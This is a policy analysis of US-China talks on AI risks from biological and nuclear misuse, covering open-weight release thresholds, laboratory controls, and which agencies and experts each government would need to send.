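An open model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since its developer can't rely on filters or account checks after release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It let vetted security partners examine the model before widening access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gave some organisations time to repair weaknesses, but in October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could still turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

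A delay would probably help less in biology. A software company can release a fix within days, whereas a country needs months or years to develop a vaccine or improve its hospitals. If a model could seriously help someone make a pathogen, its developer would have to keep the weights closed for much longer, and would lose customers to any rival that didn't.

Holding back weights is therefore one of the burdensome safeguards that each country is more likely to adopt if the other does too. The two governments would still have to agree on the level of danger and trust each other's tests. But a limit on only a few models would be much easier for Beijing to accept than a campaign against open models in general, because Chinese companies could still publish nearly all their models.

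Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face in the United States and ModelScope in China, could support such a limit by checking who downloads the most capable models and taking down versions with their safeguards removed. Determined users would find copies elsewhere, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. But each government could set rules for the platforms in its own country without regulating the other's companies.

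#### Controls on laboratories and suppliers

Screening DNA orders, vetting customers who buy specialised equipment and supervising laboratories all work regardless of which AI model an attacker has used, and they don't slow AI companies down.

Such controls also affect how much openness is safe. Tse and colleagues treat a society's ability to withstand an attack as part of the threshold, so a model could be acceptable to publish in a country with good biological defences and too dangerous to publish in one without them. But a published model can be downloaded in other countries, and the country with the weakest controls may be neither the United States nor China.

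These controls are the best place to begin because they require no agreement about open models. They don't replace the other options, because a supplier can miss a suspicious order, a state laboratory may already have everything it needs, and many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses.

None of these measures deals with a model that turns out after release to be more dangerous than its developer thought. Nobody can recall it, but the two governments could identify the model to each other through the incident channel and describe in general terms the help it gives. DNA suppliers and hosting websites in both countries could then tighten their checks. The message would have to stay confidential, since a public warning would also tell attackers which model to download.

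## Who would have to take part

A confidential warning about a dangerous open-weight model is useful only if the receiving country has people who can assess the model, assess the biology, and instruct DNA suppliers. In both countries these people work for different agencies, few of which have visibly taken part in the AI dialogue.

The people who know most about testing AI models usually lack the authority to regulate a company or commit their government to anything, and the officials with that authority usually don't know how to test a model. Asia Society's July 2026 briefing calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and identifies five jobs: testing models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, dealing with the other government, and getting a decision from the top. No agency in Washington or Beijing does all five. Presidents can therefore agree to a dialogue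 that nobody is able to turn into regular work.

The briefing probably overstates this in places. It says the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalists ran it, but the two sides also wanted different things from it, and the next administration showed little interest in continuing. Besides, few governments have a single office for any complicated negotiation. A trade delegation includes lawyers, customs officials and farm experts from several ministries, and its leader settles their disagreements. An AI delegation could work the same way if someone had the job of choosing its members and the power to make their agencies send them.

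### Washington since July

Senior officials in Washington have taken a firmer hold of AI policy since the briefing appeared, while the main testing agency has become weaker.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side because Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of. The Treasury has little experience with AI, and Asia Society expected his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that would want to take part. He was still in charge in November. He set out the agenda before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times, and afterwards announced what the presidents had agreed about military AI, according to the Singapore news site AsiaOne.

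David Sacks stepped down as White House AI chief in the spring, and the post was still vacant in July. Asia Society hoped for a successor who could connect government with industry and serve as a contact for foreign governments. On 4 October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads a new Super Intelligence Force. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the force also includes the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

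Clayton is a longtime Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry (The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026)), although he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The force is concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). Trump's list of groups the force would deal with ranged from consumers to religious organisations but did not include foreign governments.

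Clayton could still help prepare the American position, since he can ask the intelligence agencies what they know about foreign weapons programmes. But he would be an awkward person to send to the talks, because Chinese officials would probably assume that he would report anything they said to American intelligence.

CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Asia Society considers it the government's largest pool of people who know how to test them. But it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It has also lost two directors this year. In April the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

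By November CAISI still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was filling in, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause the publication of its evaluations. Its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, date from July, and in August members of Congress started asking why its reports had stopped. An agency that stops reporting on American models after publishing on Chinese ones will have trouble convincing Beijing that it is a neutral technical partner.

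Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could bring CAISI's advice to people who can act on it. It could also let those people soften findings that embarrass American companies, and Chinese officials could not tell whether a judgement was technical or political.

Several other parts of the government would be needed for talks on weapons:

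- **The State Department's arms control bureau** handles strategic stability, escalation and the military effects of new technology. Asia Society regards it as the natural home for the arms control side of the dialogue. It has no power over AI companies.
- **The National Security Council** (NSC) can bring departments together and take their disputes to the president, which matters when the Treasury, Commerce and the Pentagon disagree. It doesn't test models.
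- **The National Nuclear Security Administration** (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, comes closest to closing the gap. It has tested AI models for nuclear risks since 2024 and helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, and it also has official authority over nuclear secrets.
- **The biosecurity agencies** are scattered. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department regulate the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The Department of Health and Human Services wrote the first federal guidance on screening DNA orders, and the FBI investigates suspected attacks.

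Neither Asia Society's account of the American side nor the official texts on the dialogue name a biosecurity agency. This may be the easiest weakness in Washington's preparations to fix, because the agencies already exist and only need an invitation.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two governments had talked about AI safeguards "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). In the remarks IANS quotes, he didn't name the officials who took part.

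### An executive order about cyberattacks

The closest thing the United States has to a national system for testing advanced models is the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three agencies 60 days to design secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists them as the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. The NSA administers the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

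Developers take part voluntarily under the executive order, which expressly does not create any power to license or approve models (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

For cyberattacks, the order brings expertise and authority closer together, because the NSA has plenty of both. It does much less for weapons of mass destruction. None of the three agencies specialises in biology or chemistry. Under a threshold based on cyber skills, a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at guiding laboratory work wouldn't count as a covered frontier model, however useful it might be to a terrorist.

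Bessent expects to exchange practices for testing models before release, but the order also makes this harder. His own department helps run the newest American system for such testing, and it is the system he knows best. But the tests are secret, and Chen reported that the government had not released the criteria by early September, so his officials are less free to describe this system than any other. On biology, they would have to rely on work by CAISI and the companies.

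The order also hasn't settled which agency is in charge. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office under Sean Cairncross, helped draft it and has tried to become the lead agency on advanced models. In September, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the practice to Politico. If Washington wants to test new models before its closest ally does, it is unlikely to let Chinese testers examine an unreleased American model.

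### Beijing's leaders and ministries

Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in the AI talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that this was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). For now, both governments are handling AI through their trade talks.

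Beijing may also have considered Ding Xuexiang, and MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that it might send Cai Qi. Both men sit on the Communist Party's top committee. Cai is in effect Xi's chief of staff and holds posts on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. Asia Society notes that warnings about AI from the internet regulator would reach him quickly.

Cai would bring more authority than He, especially over the security services, but would probably also make the meeting more political, which worries MacCarthy and Schonander. Yet Quartz (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported in July that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones and would spend the next month deciding which ministries should send officials.

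It has many to choose from.

| Body | Its work on AI | Why it can't handle weapons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, North America and Oceania department | Led the Geneva delegation in 2024 | It manages relations with Washington and has no technical staff for AI. |
| Foreign Ministry, arms control department | Led an AI dialogue with Britain in 2025 | It knows the weapons treaties but can't direct the military or the regulators. |
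| Ministry of Science and Technology, under Yin Hejun | Funds research and has sent officials to AI safety summits | It doesn't decide which models companies release. |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industrial policy and technical standards | It also has the job of helping the industry grow. |
| Cyberspace Administration, under Zhuang Rongwen | Requires security assessments of large language models and clears AI services for the public | Its main business is online information and data. |
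| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Investigate cybercrime and gather intelligence | They rarely appear in diplomacy, and Americans would distrust them. |
| People's Liberation Army | Watches commercial AI for military uses | It answers to the party's Central Military Commission, which no civilian ministry can overrule. |

The Cyberspace Administration can keep an AI service from the Chinese public, a power CAISI lacks, but that doesn't mean it can test well for weapons risks. Its approval system also covers services offered inside China, so it may not reach a model whose weights a company posts for anyone in the world to download.

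China's specialists in dangerous AI mostly work elsewhere. Many work at member institutions of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was unveiled around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. CnAISDA represents Chinese AI safety work internationally. Some of its members test models, but the association is a network and does no testing of its own. It also can't regulate companies or speak for the government. America's CAISI is also weak, but it is a government agency and has standing arrangements to test the leading companies' models.

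Choosing a member of the network as CAISI's partner would also be difficult. In 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, which restricts exports, so American testers would need legal advice before sharing anything with the academy's staff. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of biological and chemical risks, but Asia Society doubts that China's testing bodies have close ties with its biosecurity experts. As of July, American officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with these Chinese specialists, even at conferences both attended.

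Asia Society thinks the dialogue could push Beijing to give a few of these institutions official authority. It suggests watching for Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. If he joins the delegation, that would be a sign that Beijing means to discuss the technical dangers.

### What outsiders would add

Officials will need help from people outside government, especially on biology. If a model gives a long, confident answer about growing a virus, testers will need a biologist to tell them whether the answer would work, whether a beginner could follow it, and whether a vaccine laboratory would ask the same question. Biologists in the two countries also have some experience agreeing on rules. In 2021, specialists from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University, with an international network of science academies, completed a code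 of conduct for scientists who work with pathogens.

The term "nuclear specialist" covers both weapons physicists and officers from the nuclear forces, who know different things. A physicist from an NNSA laboratory knows which chatbot answers would help someone build a bomb, but may know little about how a warning travels from a radar to the president. An officer from the nuclear forces knows how warnings travel, but perhaps not which chatbot answers are dangerous. A government that sent only physicists to a meeting about nuclear command would be sending the wrong experts.

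Unlike officials, AI companies know how users try to get past safeguards, how often filters make mistakes, and how long a repair would take. They also do some of the government's testing work. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, has worked with CAISI to build a set of 600 questions about chemistry work that could serve good or bad purposes (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). About 30 leading models answered roughly half correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

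A US-China group could use that last result without seeing the questions, because it suggests a weakness that developers in both countries could look for in their own models.

Companies have a financial stake in the answers. A developer will naturally prefer a danger threshold set just above its own model's level and just below a rival's. Anthropic, whose models are closed, would gain customers if governments restricted open-weight models, while Z.ai and Moonshot would lose customers. After an incident, the company that caused it is likely to know the most about what happened. Even the maker of a test may have an interest, since Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

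Without the companies, the talks would lack technical knowledge, so it would be better to limit their role than to exclude them. Company engineers could explain how a safeguard works and whether a proposed change is practical, then leave before officials set the threshold. At least one independent expert should hear the same evidence. That would be easier to arrange in Washington than in Beijing, where companies have more reason to say what the government wants to hear.

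Interpreters would matter more than usual because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes a meeting on AI safety may appear to be proposing one on national security. English speakers also distinguish biosafety (preventing accidents) from biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse), but the usual Chinese term, *shengwu anquan*, covers both. A Chinese delegation could therefore bring experts on laboratory accidents to a meeting that the Americans meant to be about terrorists.

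Trump's preferred term, "SI", could also cause confusion in translation. If an interpreter translates it literally as "superintelligence", Chinese officials may think the Americans mean machines that don't exist yet. If the interpreter says "artificial intelligence" instead, the Americans may complain that Beijing is ignoring the term they say both leaders accepted. The analyst Paul Triolo told Quartz he expected the two sides to use the first meeting to try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier AI model is. Even that may be difficult, because the American definition under the June order depends partly on secret tests.

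### Two subjects, seat by seat

Before the Shenzhen summit, the investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* who would sit at each end of the incident channel. The same question applies to every subject the dialogue might take up, and the answers vary widely.

One possible agenda item on biological weapons is to agree on how to test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, and on how the two countries would warn each other about users who try to make one. A possible nuclear item is to agree that an officer must check any AI-generated warning of attack against separate data before it reaches a leader. Bessent and He already lead the talks, and the other people named below are suggestions.

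| Item | Seat to fill | United States | China | Is there a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Someone who can commit the government | Bessent | He Lifeng | Yes. They already negotiate with each other. |
| Biological misuse | Someone who tests AI models | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory or another CnAISDA member | **No.** The Chinese institutions can test models, but none has CAISI's official role. |
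| Biological misuse | A specialist in dangerous pathogens | The CDC | China's own disease control centre | Yes, though neither has a known part in the dialogue. |
| Biological misuse | Someone who can find a suspect | The FBI | Ministry of Public Security | Yes, but Beijing has suspended legal cooperation before. |
| Biological misuse | An engineer who can change a model's safeguards | Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Alibaba, Z.ai or Moonshot | Yes, but they are competitors. |
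| Nuclear command | Someone who can commit the nuclear forces | Trump, advised by the NSC and the Pentagon | Xi, as head of the Central Military Commission | Only at the very top. |
| Nuclear command | A diplomat who knows nuclear agreements | The State Department's arms control bureau | The Foreign Ministry's arms control department | Yes, but China suspended their formal talks in 2024. |
| Nuclear command | An officer who knows how warnings reach leaders | US Strategic Command | The Rocket Force or the commission's joint staff | **Not in practice.** China has such officers but has not been known to send them to AI talks. |
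| Nuclear command | Someone who tests military AI | Emil Michael's research office at the Pentagon | A military research institute | **Unknown.** Outsiders can't tell which institute has this job. |

Beijing should be able to fill the missing seat for biological misuse fairly easily by naming one laboratory as its official tester and having it report to the delegation's leader. This wouldn't require a new law or agency, and Chinese companies would have little to fear from a laboratory that only compared methods. Washington would also have to make changes, because a temporary director with a small budget and an unclear line of command would be a poor partner.

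Finding participants for the nuclear item is harder. Chinese commanders have good reason not to describe their warning system to the country it is meant to watch, and American officers would hesitate for the same reason. Naming a civilian laboratory instead would not help, because its staff wouldn't know how the system worked.

Nobody is on both lists. A single delegation would have to be very large to handle both subjects properly, and its biologists would have nothing to do while the officers discussed radar. Two small groups would make better use of everyone's time. Splitting the talks would also protect each half a little, because Beijing could refuse to discuss its nuclear forces and still continue the talks on biology.

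### Finance officials or arms controllers?

Bessent's main advantage is that he can get a decision from Trump. Asia Society describes the Treasury as close to the president and He Lifeng as the manager of China's trade negotiations with Washington. Their teams had held eight rounds of trade talks by September, so AI is now part of a series of meetings that both governments want to continue. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, which never reached a second round.

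But AI may get only the time left over after other topics. China Daily's report of the New York talks has a single sentence on AI, after several on the economy. A dispute over tariffs could also end the meetings. Neither man has special knowledge of pathogens or missile warnings, so they could easily approve a reassuring sentence that specialists would find empty. Bessent's loose wording about humans in military decisions is an example.

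Arms control officials would draft more carefully. They know how to define a trigger, share a fact without revealing its source, and check whether the other side has kept its promises. They also know the biological and chemical weapons treaties, and both countries have an arms control office.

The arms control departments can't deliver much by themselves because they have no authority over AI companies. Asia Society thinks an arms control approach may prove unworkable for commercial models because so much money is involved. Even the label "arms control" could do harm, since neither Beijing nor Trump is keen to negotiate limits. If the AI dialogue moved to these departments, Beijing might treat it as one more negotiation to postpone.

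Talks on biological misuse would work better if Bessent and He stayed in charge and arms control officials ran the working group beneath them. The group could settle definitions and procedures between the trade rounds, then bring the two men a page to approve. Bessent would have to give up some control over the details, and the State Department would have to send people who are content to work for the Treasury.

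Military officers should run the nuclear item, not finance officials. The Chinese text of September 2026 includes a commitment to a memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication and prevention, and a rule about AI-generated warnings would fit there. The officers negotiating it would be familiar with warning systems. But earlier military channels failed, which is a reason to start the biological group first.
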